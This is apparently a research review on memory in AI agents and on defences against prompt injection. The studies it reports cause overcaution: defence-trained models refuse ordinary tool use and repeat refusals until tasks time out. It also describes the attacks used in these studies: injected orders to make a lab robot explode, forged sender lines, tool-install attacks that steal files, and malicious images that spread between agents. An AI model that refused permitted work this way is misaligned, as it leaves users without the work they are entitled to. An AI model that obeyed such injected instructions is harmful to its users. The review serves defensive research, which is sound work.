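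Some of these errors may stem from the experiment's design, because an agent that doesn't know it failed can easily mistake a useless search for a good strategy. But memory helped little even when the lessons were correct. In five combinations of model, system and environment, the team kept only the lessons that people had verified. The agents then repaired slightly more of the old tasks, but in four of the five combinations they still scored no higher on held-out tasks than with no memory. Many correct lessons were too specific to the steps and conditions of the original task to be useful elsewhere.

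### What successful examples add

Zhao and colleagues then relaxed the rules in several ways, using Qwen3.5-27B. In one version, the agent received the official grade and feedback after each failure, sometimes including the actions it should have taken. In another, it could return to the failed task for 10 more turns to investigate what had gone wrong. Both changes improved held-out scores only modestly. Allowing 20 turns instead of 10 added little.

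Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more. A mixture of successes and failures also helped, though usually less than successes alone. A failed attempt at the Lisbon booking may show that one search tool is unreliable, but a successful one shows a complete sequence of steps from search to confirmation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to failures because the tasks also differed. The successful examples came from tasks the model had solved in all three preliminary attempts, while the failures came from tasks it had never solved. Lessons from manageable tasks may transfer better whether or not the model solves them. A fairer test would compare successful and failed attempts at the same tasks.

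Either explanation favours weakened problems over full-strength ones, since a weakened problem is more manageable and more likely to produce a success. SENTINEL's easier variants were meant to supply such successes during training. Zhao and colleagues did not draw memories from easier variants, so whether doing so would close the gap remains untested.

### Why a model may copy the call that failed

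An agent can learn the wrong thing from a failure without misunderstanding it, because language models tend to repeat text they have just read and the usual record of a failure contains the exact call that failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, August 2026) measured how strongly this affects six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

The measurement, called corrective gain, compares the probability that the model writes a certain wrong call before and after the harness records it as a failure:

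G = log p(call, before) − log p(call, after)

A positive G means the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call, as intended. If the probability instead rises from 1% to 5%, G is log(0.01 / 0.05), or about −1.6.

Gumaan built a simulated office with 12 tools and altered correct calls in fixed ways, such as by omitting an argument or misspelling a tool's name. G was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 per call, which made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. When the model had to choose among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. The correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but by much less.

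To separate copying from misunderstanding, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that only acknowledged the call. The models were still much more likely to repeat the failed call. In the simulated office, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the total effect, and the error message for the rest. In a second test, where three of the models repaired short programs, the error message slightly discouraged repetition, but the tendency to copy was far stronger.

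The proposed fix is to describe the failure without quoting the call. Instead of the full flight search and its error, the harness might record "attempt 1 failed: flight search, the date was badly formatted". This removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked about as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the wording. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls barely changed the measurement.

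Gumaan also tested one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tasks with different ways of recording failures. The table shows the share of tasks it solved and the share of its failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failed call.

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved (%) | Repeated failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Records the call and the error | 42 | 31 |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58 | 24 |
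| Describes the failure without the call | 33 | 16 |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33 | 80 |
| Records the call and the error, but blocks exact repeats | 42 | 8 |
| Describes the failure and blocks exact repeats | 33 | 7 |

The model repeated itself most when the failed attempt was deleted. It always chose its most likely next token, so when it saw the same text as before, it wrote the same call again. Describing the failure roughly halved repetition, but the model solved two fewer tasks. One reason it didn't solve more is that this very small model often wrote ordinary prose when it should have called a tool.

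The effect may be much weaker in the models that most agents use. In the simulated office, it shrank as models got larger within each family, and exact repetition was the most likely output mainly in one family, SmolLM2. Repetition is also sometimes correct. A search that timed out may well succeed the second time, whereas Gumaan's calls were wrong, so repeating them could not work.

These tests concern failures within a single task, but they suggest a risk for memory systems that store complete failed attempts, because the agent will read the failed calls again in later tasks. Written lessons omit the exact wording of the failed calls but can contain the errors that Zhao and colleagues found.

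### Errors that return through memory

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. Suppose a note wrongly advises the booking agent to search only for flights on weekdays. The agent follows it, and the harness stores a record of the booking. Someone later deletes the note, but the model sees the weekday search in the stored record and writes the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

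Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores only the attempts and their outcomes. Before each task, it retrieves similar attempts and either shows them to the agent directly or uses them to write guidance that it discards after the task. The guidance can be a pattern of actions, a plan, or a warning based on failures. A selector chooses among these options according to what has worked on similar tasks. It chose warnings for 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark.

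The team tested three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Averaged over the nine pairings of model and benchmark, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of held-out tasks. Storing only attempts gave 53.5%, storing only written lessons gave 49.0%, and storing both gave 49.3%. An agent without memory scored about 41%, so every kind of memory helped on average. These memories could come from successes as well as failures, unlike those in the failure-only study.

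A more direct comparison kept the temporary guidance and varied whether the system stored it for later tasks. The table shows held-out success rates in per cent.

| Model | Benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | WebShop | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
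| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Llama lost almost all the benefit of memory when the guidance was stored, while Qwen lost only part of it. This is good evidence that old guidance can interfere with performance, but it doesn't show that errors were reproduced. Old guidance could also do harm simply because it suits the new task less well than fresh guidance.

The evidence that harmful lessons lead to new harmful ones is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson as harmful if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower when they used it. In most of the six settings they examined, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from attempts that had used a flagged lesson. The largest difference was 55 points. However, agents may use some lessons mainly on difficult tasks, which would make even sound lessons look harmful. The team also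 does not report how many lessons were in each group.

A small experiment suggests that useful lessons can help more than wrong ones hurt. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks without supplied skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong skills therefore led to only about one more failure, although this result does not show how much harm they might do over many rounds of learning.

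### Showing a lesson only when it applies

A correct lesson can also do harm if it appears at the wrong time. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent whose memory contained three rules for recovering from failed searches. The agent found a suitable product at once but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

The team first tested this with ACE, a system that keeps a growing list of advice in the agent's context. Removing the lessons about failures raised ACE's score on held-out shopping tasks from 0.335 to 0.391 out of 1. On Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, the share of steps completed rose from 0.562 to 0.643. So on average, the lessons hurt performance where they did not apply more than they helped where they did.

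Sentry shows the agent such lessons only when it detects a problem. At each step, a language model checks the agent's recent actions for problems such as repeating the same actions without progress. If it finds one, Sentry gives the agent up to five lessons about similar failures. It then monitors the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent seems to have recovered. Sentry has no information about whether the agent completed the task when it makes this decision.

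The table compares versions of Sentry on held-out tasks. All the versions with lessons started from the same list, which came from 50 other tasks.

| Version | WebShop | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without Sentry | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Sentry without lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Lessons shown only after a matching failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same, with the full list always visible | 0.296 | 0.599 |
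| Lessons shown after a matching failure, with new ones added | 0.495 | 0.729 |

Lessons from failures can thus help on new tasks. This is a fairly clear case of same-type transfer, because Sentry looks for lessons about the kind of failure that just occurred. The result is compatible with the failure-only study because each of Sentry's lessons comes from a failure that the agent overcame, so the memory contains both a mistake and a response that worked. PALADIN's training examples have the same structure.

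The timing of help also matters for ordinary work. When Ji and colleagues removed the check for whether the agent needed help, the agent scored 0.136 on WebShop, below the 0.170 it scored in that test with no help.

### When lessons from failures beat lessons from successes

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. They compared lessons from successful attempts, failed attempts and both, using ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. Lessons from failures alone led to higher scores than lessons from successes alone, and using both worked best.

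Several differences could explain this. Lee and colleagues told the model whether each attempt had succeeded, and they used a general sample of training tasks instead of tasks the agent had repeatedly failed. Their agent was also fairly capable, solving 56% to 84% of such tasks without memory. Such an agent may already know most of what it could learn from its successes, and so learn more from its occasional failures.

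Even so, lessons from failures were riskier. The team measured how often an agent with memory failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. Among agents given only lessons, this rate was highest when all the lessons came from failures, at 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld.

Their remedy, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the full record of the attempt behind it, so the agent can check the lesson before following it. With these links, the two rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9%. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links.

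Memory does not cause every failure of this kind. When agents repeated the tasks without memory, the rate was still 9.7% across the eight sets, because an agent's results vary between attempts. The team also examined 355 cases in which an agent with some form of memory failed a task that it had solved three times without it. A language model traced 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed. In 20% of all cases, the lesson itself was wrong.

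### Memory from an agent's ordinary work

The strongest evidence that memory helps on new tasks comes from IBM's *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026). Agents wrote lessons from their own attempts at AppWorld tasks, and a pipeline merged duplicates into guidelines. The same model performed the tasks, wrote the lessons and merged them, without human labels or a stronger teacher. The table shows percentage success rates on 168 held-out tasks.

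| Model | No memory | All guidelines | Best version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 95.2 (207 guidelines) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | – | 94.6 (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 (72) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 89.3 (191) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 64.6 | 64.6 (87) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 | 55.4 (about 29) |

The team chose the best version using the test tasks, which inflates its score. The column for all guidelines is more reliable because the team decided before testing to use all of them. DeepSeek's gain also held on a harder set of tasks, where its success rate rose from 60.4% to 72.9%.

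These gains are compatible with the finding that failures alone teach little. Of the 290 lessons DeepSeek wrote, 228 came from successes and 62 from failures, and the team did not test the two groups separately. They also measured only overall success, so the results cannot show whether a lesson about one kind of failure helped with another.

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model. DeepSeek's score rose from 82.7% with 12 guidelines to 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191. Most of the 191 came from a single lesson each, and a short summary would have left them out. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did better with about 29 guidelines than with all 199.

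The evidence is less conclusive for the weaker model. It solved only seven more tasks with fewer guidelines, and the team treats differences of less than about five as noise. The smaller set also included guidelines chosen to suit each task, so its relevance rather than its length may explain the gain. The benefit of memory also doesn't follow a simple pattern across models, since Gemma and GLM-5 gained almost nothing.

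A larger memory also uses more tokens, because the agent rereads the guidelines at every step. The full set increased DeepSeek's token use per task by 78%, while 47 guidelines increased it by 27%. For gpt-oss-120b, the selected guidelines added only about 5%.

IBM has also built the memory into its products. In tests of its CUGA assistant, 164 guidelines raised GLM-5.3-Flash's success rate on AppWorld from 87.8% to 93.2%, averaged over two runs. With GPT-4.1, the gain was only 1.4 points, which is within the noise. In a single example from another product, an agent tried to submit an expense claim before converting the receipt to an accepted format and had to submit it again. In a later task with a different employee and file type, it retrieved the lesson from that mistake, converted the receipt first and submitted the claim once.

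A guideline that many attempts support can still be wrong. After several attempts, the agent had learned to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. It assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned only five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously solved. Jayaram and colleagues corrected the guideline by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then solved the task again, and its success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. The pipeline counts how many lessons support each guideline but cannot detect when a guideline is wrong, and Jayaram and colleagues advise against running such a memory unattended without a way to detect these errors.

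## Planted memories of attacks safely handled

In simulations, planting false memories of refused attacks in agents' histories made later attacks less likely to succeed, with little measured loss of cooperation. But a memory of having complied with an attack makes an agent much more likely to comply again.

### Vaccines in a simulated laboratory

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, call these planted memories vaccines. In their simulated chemistry laboratory, each of the seven agents has a role, such as manager, safety consultant or robot technician, and can message the others or run code. The manager first receives an ordinary research task. Once the agents have processed two messages, an attacker instructs one of them to make the laboratory robot cause an explosion and to pass the instruction on. The instruction then spreads from agent to agent, usually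 in new wording.

The team compared four defences, each applied to every agent:

- Passive instructions ask the agent to watch for suspicious messages and keep to its normal rules.
- Active instructions also ask it to warn the other agents.
- A passive vaccine is a false memory of refusing. In one example, a message orders the agent to flood the laboratory to test the drains, and the agent ignores it as probably malicious.
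- An active vaccine is a false memory of refusing and also acting against the spread. In one example, a message orders the agent to ship microscopes to an outside address, and the agent warns a colleague of a possible security breach.

In one simulation with active vaccines, the first agent obeyed the attacker and sent the order to the manager. The manager did not carry out the order and instead asked a colleague to report any unusual activity. That colleague passed the warning on, and the attack went no further.

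### Robustness and cooperation

Peigné and colleagues measured robustness as the share of simulations that ended without an explosion. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, using each of 12 malicious instructions three times.

To measure cooperation, they gave 30 agents from undisturbed simulations six unusual but harmless requests, such as studying the health effects of low-level radiation. The score is the share of requests the agents followed. Each cell in the table shows robustness first and cooperation second, both in per cent.

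| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1 / 91.7 | 72.2 / 80.0 | 66.7 / 87.8 | 94.4 / 97.2 | 80.6 / 95.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 / 64.4 | 100 / 29.4 | 100 / 42.8 | 94.4 / 63.9 | 91.7 / 62.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 80.6 / 97.8 | 94.4 / 68.3 | 91.7 / 74.4 | 77.8 / 96.7 | 97.2 / 97.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 80.6 / 91.7 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 16.7 | 100 / 91.7 | 94.4 / 92.2 |
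| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 / 92.2 | 69.4 / 63.9 | 80.6 / 77.8 | 50.0 / 91.1 | 86.1 / 90.6 |
| Reported average | 76.7 / 87.1 | 87.2 / 52.3 | 87.8 / 60.7 | 83.3 / 87.5 | 90.0 / 87.6 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores can't be used to estimate how often current agents would fall for such an attack. The cooperation averages differ slightly from the averages of the table's five rows. They may include a sixth model that the table leaves out, since the reported total of 5,400 trials would fit six models.

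The trade-off between robustness and cooperation came almost entirely from the instructions. They raised average robustness by about 11 points, but passive instructions lowered cooperation by 35 points and active ones by 26. The August version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion with either kind of instruction, but with active ones it followed only one in six harmless requests. The vaccines changed average cooperation by at most half a point.

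Active vaccines had the highest average robustness, but they beat active instructions by only four of 180 simulations. The stronger result is that they protected about as well as the instructions without the same loss of cooperation. The vaccines' effects varied by model. The passive vaccine did not protect GPT-4o mini, and GPT-3.5 Turbo caused more explosions with an active vaccine than with no defence.

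The cooperation test may have missed the most likely side effect, which is that vaccinated agents doubt genuine urgent orders. The test's requests sound alarming because they involve poisons or radiation, whereas the false memories concern urgent orders to damage, move or shut things down. In one memory, the agent is told to evacuate the laboratory because of possible contamination, and it doubts the order. Such an order could be genuine in a real laboratory, but the test included no similar ones. Peigné and colleagues also did not measure whether the vaccinated team finished its research.

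None of the vaccines mentioned an explosion, so the protection extended to a new malicious goal. But this is evidence of only modest transfer across attack types, because both the memories and the attacks consist of suspicious, mostly urgent orders sent directly to an agent in the same laboratory. The team did not test data theft or instructions hidden in a web page, and they describe their attacks as simple.

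### Memories of refusing and of complying

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, October 2026) tests both kinds of memory on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent receives tasks from a remote agent through A2A, a standard protocol for messages between agents. In the attack, the remote agent asks it to install and then use a tool, which would let the attacker run commands and steal a decoy file.

Han's main measure, the semantic breach rate, is the share of attacks that the model does not refuse, including those the harness then blocks. The false memory is a short note about how the agent handled an earlier request from a remote agent. It describes either a failed attack, in which the agent refused the request, or a successful one, in which the agent carried it out. Some agents received both versions.

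Han used two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A strong label warns the agent that the message is untrusted, while a weak label only identifies the channel it came through. In one set-up the attacker also added a line falsely attributing the message to the user. The table gives breach rates in per cent, with 20 attacks per cell in the first four rows.

| Set-up | No memory | Refused | Complied | Both, complied first | Both, refused first |
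|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, strong label | 10 | 0 | 80 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Code, strong label, forged sender | 85 | 5 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| OpenClaw, weak label | 55 | 20 | 95 | 80 | 90 |
| OpenClaw, strong label | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| All four | 40.0 | 6.2 | 81.2 | 41.2 | 43.8 |

A memory of refusing cut the breach rate from 40.0% to 6.2%, while a memory of complying raised it to 81.2%. The attacker obtained the decoy file in none of the 80 attacks on agents that remembered refusing, but in 67.5% of those on agents that remembered complying. When agents had both memories, the breach rate was close to the baseline in three of the four set-ups, and the order of the memories made little difference.

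The remembered request was almost identical to the tested one, naming the same tool and asking the agent to use it for the same purpose. The result therefore shows that the model tends to repeat an earlier decision about the same request, but it is no evidence of protection against new kinds of attack. Peigné and colleagues' older experiment was a more demanding test of such protection.

The effect of complying is especially concerning for agents that write their own memories. Han's note reads like a record of a completed job, with the results returned as requested, and does not describe the request as an attack. A memory system that learns from successful tasks could store such a note just as it would store a record of an ordinary flight booking, and one successful attack would then make the next one easier.

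Han tested only one model with memories. The four set-ups were chosen for their earlier results, which Han reused as the baseline, so some of the more extreme baseline figures may be partly due to chance. But the difference between 6.2% and 81.2% is far too large for chance to explain.

Han did not give agents with false memories any ordinary tasks, so it is unknown whether a memory of refusing makes them reject legitimate requests. The strong label sometimes had this effect. In Claude Code, GLM-5.3 registered a harmless calculator tool in all 20 attempts without the label and refused in all 20 with it. In OpenClaw, all three models tested completed their tasks despite the label. The drawback of written warnings that Peigné and colleagues found can therefore still appear in 2026 models, but it depends heavily on the model and the harness.

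### AgentAntibody, a memory that grows with use

A developer who plants a memory has to guess which attacks will come. *AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, August 2026) instead builds the memory from attacks that the agent encounters. It stores records called antibodies, which a separate model uses to check what the agent reads.

Suppose a user asks an agent to handle requests for a financial report, and an outsider emails asking for a copy. Sending it fits the task, but this user wants to approve any sharing of internal documents outside the company. The first time the agent sends the report without approval, the user marks the action as harmful. AgentAntibody then writes an antibody that describes the pattern without names or addresses and includes conditions for recognising it, exceptions and a response.

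For later messages, the checking model scores how well three features match the antibody: what the message tries to make the agent do (s_i), how it tries to do so (s_m) and how this relates to the user's goal (s_g). The overall match is

C = G · (s_i + s_m + s_g) / 3

G is 0 if an exception applies, such as when the user has already approved the transfer. Otherwise it is the share of the antibody's conditions that hold. In Weng and colleagues' example, the three scores are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00 and every condition holds, so C is 0.92. This exceeds the antibody's threshold of 0.75, so the agent asks the user before sending the report. If the user marks an intervention as a false alarm, the system adds an exception or raises the threshold.

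The team tested AgentAntibody on two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and on their own LatentBoundaryBench, where the harmful requests fit the stated task but break a rule the user has not mentioned. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Flash as percentages. In the last column, the memory began with general antibodies written by volunteers.

| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | Empty memory at start | General antibodies at start |
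|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 76.6 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| AgentDojo | Clean tasks completed | 85.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| AgentDyn | Successful attacks | 75.0 | 18.8 | 10.4 |
| AgentDyn | Clean tasks completed | 71.1 | 62.2 | 58.9 |
| LatentBoundaryBench | Successful attacks | 100.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| LatentBoundaryBench | Clean tasks completed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Protection improved quickly when the memory started empty. Averaged over the three benchmarks, 35.0% of the first five attacks succeeded, but only about three of the remaining 75 did, which brought the overall rate down to 6.1%. After all 80 attacks, the memory held an average of 2.44 antibodies, so each one covered many attacks.

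This is strong evidence of transfer between attacks of the same type, but it provides little evidence about new types, because Weng and colleagues drew the early and later attacks from the same pool and did not reserve any type for the later set. In LatentBoundaryBench, each agent faces only two kinds of rule violation. The general antibodies are a better test of transfer to new types, since the three volunteers wrote them without seeing the attacks. These antibodies reduced the number of successful attacks, although the volunteers may have thought of the same common types as the benchmarks' designers.

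The abstract description seems essential. When the team stored the exact text of past attacks instead, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini in LatentBoundaryBench rose from 2.5% to 100%. But that version looked for exact matches, so the result does not show how well a model would generalise if it read the old attacks itself.

AgentAntibody blocks only the affected action, which limits the disruption to ordinary work. With a version that abandoned the whole task after a match, GPT-4o mini completed 13.8% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 57.5% with the normal version. Gemini's success rate on clean AgentDyn tasks still fell by about 9 points with an empty starting memory and 12 with the general antibodies.

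The system also depends on someone noticing that an attack has succeeded. In the experiments, the benchmark's grader did this, labelling up to ten successful attacks and ten false alarms for each agent. A real user might never notice that a document had gone to the wrong person.

### Cowpox, a protective sample that spreads

Every agent in Peigné and colleagues' laboratory needed its own vaccine, which may be impossible in a large network where different people control the agents. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a few guard agents to protect such a network.

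The simulation has 128 agents that chat in pairs about images. Each agent keeps an album of ten images and chooses one that suits its recent conversations. The attacker alters an image so that agents tend to choose it and then produce malicious text. Whenever an agent shares the altered image, the image enters its partner's album.

When a guard receives the image and detects the malicious output, it creates a harmless "cure" image that agents are even more likely to choose. The cure then spreads the same way as the attack. It works by displacing the malicious image and, unlike a vaccine, gives the agent no example of a safe response.

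Wu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation. If r is the share of infected agents and c the share with the cure, then r changes in each round by

Δr = ½ [β r (1 − r − c) − (ε − η) r c]

Here β is the chance that an infected agent infects an unprotected one, ε the chance that a cured agent cures an infected one, and η the chance that an infected agent reinfects a cured one. The factor of ½ appears because only half the agents receive an image in each round.

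When β = 0.8, ε = 0.8, η = 0.2 and half the agents are infected, the infected share grows by 6.5 percentage points if 10% of agents have the cure, but shrinks by 4 points if 40% do. Wu and colleagues prove that the infection eventually dies out whenever ε is greater than η, assuming agents keep an unlimited chat history.

With four guards among the 128 agents, the infected share peaked at 55% to 78%, depending on the attack and the type of cure, and fell to about 3% or less by round 50. Without guards, it was still 94% to 99% at round 50. Even with guards, 84% to 92% of agents had been infected at least once by round 32. Cowpox therefore mainly helps the network recover and prevents relatively few first infections.

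The guards can respond to an attack they have never seen because they look for malicious output rather than a particular image. The other agents get narrower protection, since each cure counters one detected image. In one test, the attacker used the cure to build a stronger malicious image. The second outbreak was smaller than the first, so the old cure gave some protection against this close variant. Wu and colleagues studied only one kind of network, and a different one would require changes to both the attack and the cure.

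Cowpox barely affected the quality of the agents' answers when there was no attack. But after an outbreak, the agents tended to keep choosing the same one or two cure images, which could make their conversations repetitive.

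## When training on attacks damages ordinary agent work

Planting memories of refused attacks barely reduced cooperation in the simulated laboratory, but training a model on attacks can do much more damage. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found that some models trained to resist prompt injection could hardly do ordinary agent work. Other ways of training on attacks avoid most of this damage.

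### What defence training teaches

Li and Zhao tested three defences. StruQ uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to follow the user's instruction when the accompanying text contains another one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also show the model a wrong answer to avoid. For example, the user asks for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and the accompanying text adds a question about dinosaurs. The good answer is the function, and the bad answer is about dinosaurs. The loss is

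L = −log σ(β · [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

where p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed weight. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. The third defence comes from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, who revised SecAlign to preserve a model's usefulness.

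SecAlign's original tests each consisted of one prompt and one answer, without tools. With SecAlign, the strongest attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B at most 8% of the time, and the quality of the model's ordinary answers did not fall. But a model could have done this well even if it had lost the ability to call a tool.

### Failures at the first step

Li and Zhao ran the defended models on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work. The tasks contained no real attacks, though each tool output had a 30% chance of including an attack-like phrase. The figures are percentages of tasks.

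| Model | Defence | Failed at first step | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.1 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 77.3 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 47.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 5.2 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.1 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 76.3 | 14.4 |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4 | 1.0 |

At the first step, the agent has read only its instructions and the task, so tool output cannot have caused these failures. The StruQ models mostly wrote calls that the harness could not parse, while the SecAlign models refused to use their tools.

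After one refusal, an agent can spend the rest of the task repeating it. The harness treats a refusal as a recoverable error and prompts the model to try another approach, up to a limit of ten steps. When the task was to find a quarterly report, undefended Llama listed the files and finished in two steps. The SecAlign version replied that it could not access files, and it repeated this until time ran out. Retrying did not help because the refusals came from the model's training, which a new prompt does not change. The earlier refusals also stayed in the model's context, and Gumaan's experiments suggest that models tend to copy such text.

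In more than half of all tasks, Mistral with SecAlign took a valid first step but still timed out. In one banking task, it checked the balance correctly and then refused nine times to make the transfer.

The completion rates may count every task the agent declared finished, whether or not the result was correct. Li and Zhao define a completed task as one that ends with the correct result, but the completed and timed-out tasks add up to 100% for every model. That would mean no agent ever finished with a wrong result, which is implausible for such small models. Llama with StruQ finished 41.2% of tasks within two steps, although only 22.7% of its first steps were valid. It therefore seems to have finished at least 18.5% of tasks without a single working tool call. If so, the table understates the damage from StruQ on Llama.

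### Learning the wrong feature

Li and Zhao attribute the damage to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a superficial feature that happens to separate the training examples. An injected instruction is malicious because it comes from an outsider and works against the user's wishes. But if the injected instructions in training always come last, the model can learn to ignore whatever comes last. If they often contain the word "override", it can learn to reject any text containing that word, including a software manual.

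*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used harmless prompts to test whether defences rely on shortcuts. When a prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without StruQ, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Inserting one word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while a neutral technical term of similar length had no such effect. The tests are well controlled, but they involve single answers and no tools.

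The best evidence from agent work comes from the Meta-SecAlign experiments, because Chen and colleagues changed the training data and measured the effect. SecAlign reduced Llama 3.3 70B's success on clean AgentDojo tasks from 59.8% to 6.2%, so the harm is not limited to small models. In training, SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the text. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and a model trained this way could respond to it with an empty message.

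The team tried placing about half of the injected instructions at the beginning. Separately, they replaced the example answers from an old OpenAI model with answers Llama had written to the same prompts without the injection. The table shows success rates on clean AgentDojo tasks in per cent.

| Position of injected instructions | Old model's answers | Llama's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| End only | 6.2 | 15.5 |
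| Beginning or end | 15.5 | 84.5 |

Each change alone undid little of the damage, but both together removed it. The position shortcut therefore explains only part of the damage, and imitating another model's answers did about as much harm. The rise above the original 59.8% is specific to this model, which had often repeated tool calls in loops or failed to write a usable one. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered success on clean tasks by one to two percentage points.

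The refusals that Li and Zhao observed may also have a simpler cause in the preferred responses they trained on. In the original SecAlign, the preferred response always carries out the user's task. But in the example Li and Zhao print from their SecAlign training data, the user asks for the contents of a file that includes an injected command, and the preferred response only declines to follow the command and warns about it. A model trained on many such responses could learn to refuse directly, without any shortcut based on position or wording.

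Neither version of the training data covered multi-step work. The original SecAlign used general instructions with single answers. Li and Zhao describe prompts about banking, travel and office work, but each has only one preferred and one rejected response. They recommend training on complete agent trajectories as a future improvement.

### Whether defended models were less secure

Li and Zhao also report that defence training made some models less secure. Undefended Llama 3 refused 82.7% of 289 attacks, compared with 37.4% for the StruQ version and 26.7% for the SecAlign version. For Mistral, StruQ raised the refusal rate from 12.8% to 18.0%, while SecAlign lowered it to 6.6%.

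The Llama result follows almost directly from how Li and Zhao chose their prompts. They started with 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks, and picked 160 attacks because undefended models refused them and defended ones complied. They picked another 129 because these had got past several defences. They meant the 61 harmless prompts to be ones that only defended models refused, so the false refusal rates of 25% to 71% are inflated too. They describe the selection as a stress test that shows kinds of failure rather than overall performance.

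The results for Meta-SecAlign are more informative because they appear to come from all 1,000 prompts. It refused 68.0% of attacks, compared with 79.6% for the undefended model. However, the method is designed for systems that put outside text in a separate channel, and when Li and Zhao did this, it refused 79.6%, the same as the undefended model. Some of the attacks were harmful requests made directly by the user, which neither SecAlign nor Meta-SecAlign is claimed to stop. The score also counts only refusals as successes, whereas both methods train a model to ignore an injection and continue its task.

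In tests with injections in tool outputs, SecAlign reduced the success rate of attacks on the 70B model from 14.7% to 0%. But the model completed only 6.2% of tasks without injections, and an attacker has little to hijack in an agent that does almost nothing. Attack success rates are therefore informative only alongside success rates on ordinary tasks.

### Training that preserves useful instructions

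Subtler damage can remain after the repairs in Meta-SecAlign. Tool outputs often contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as entering a code sent by email to confirm a password change. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that defended models sometimes stopped at such a step and asked the user for the code, although they could have read it themselves and had been told to finish the task alone. The models had trained much more on rejecting instructions in outside text than on following legitimate ones.

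RAISED addresses this with multi-step training examples. The model invents small tool-use tasks in which it has to follow guidance from a tool, then solves them and writes injections for some of the tool outputs. A copy of the model then trains on both versions of each attempt, with the loss

L = Σ KL(q_i ‖ p(· | h_i′))

Here q_i is the original model's probability for each possible next token when the text is clean, and p is the probability under the model being trained. The text so far, h_i′, is sometimes clean and sometimes contains the injection. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The model therefore learns to continue as if the injection were absent, without learning to ignore the rest of the tool's output.

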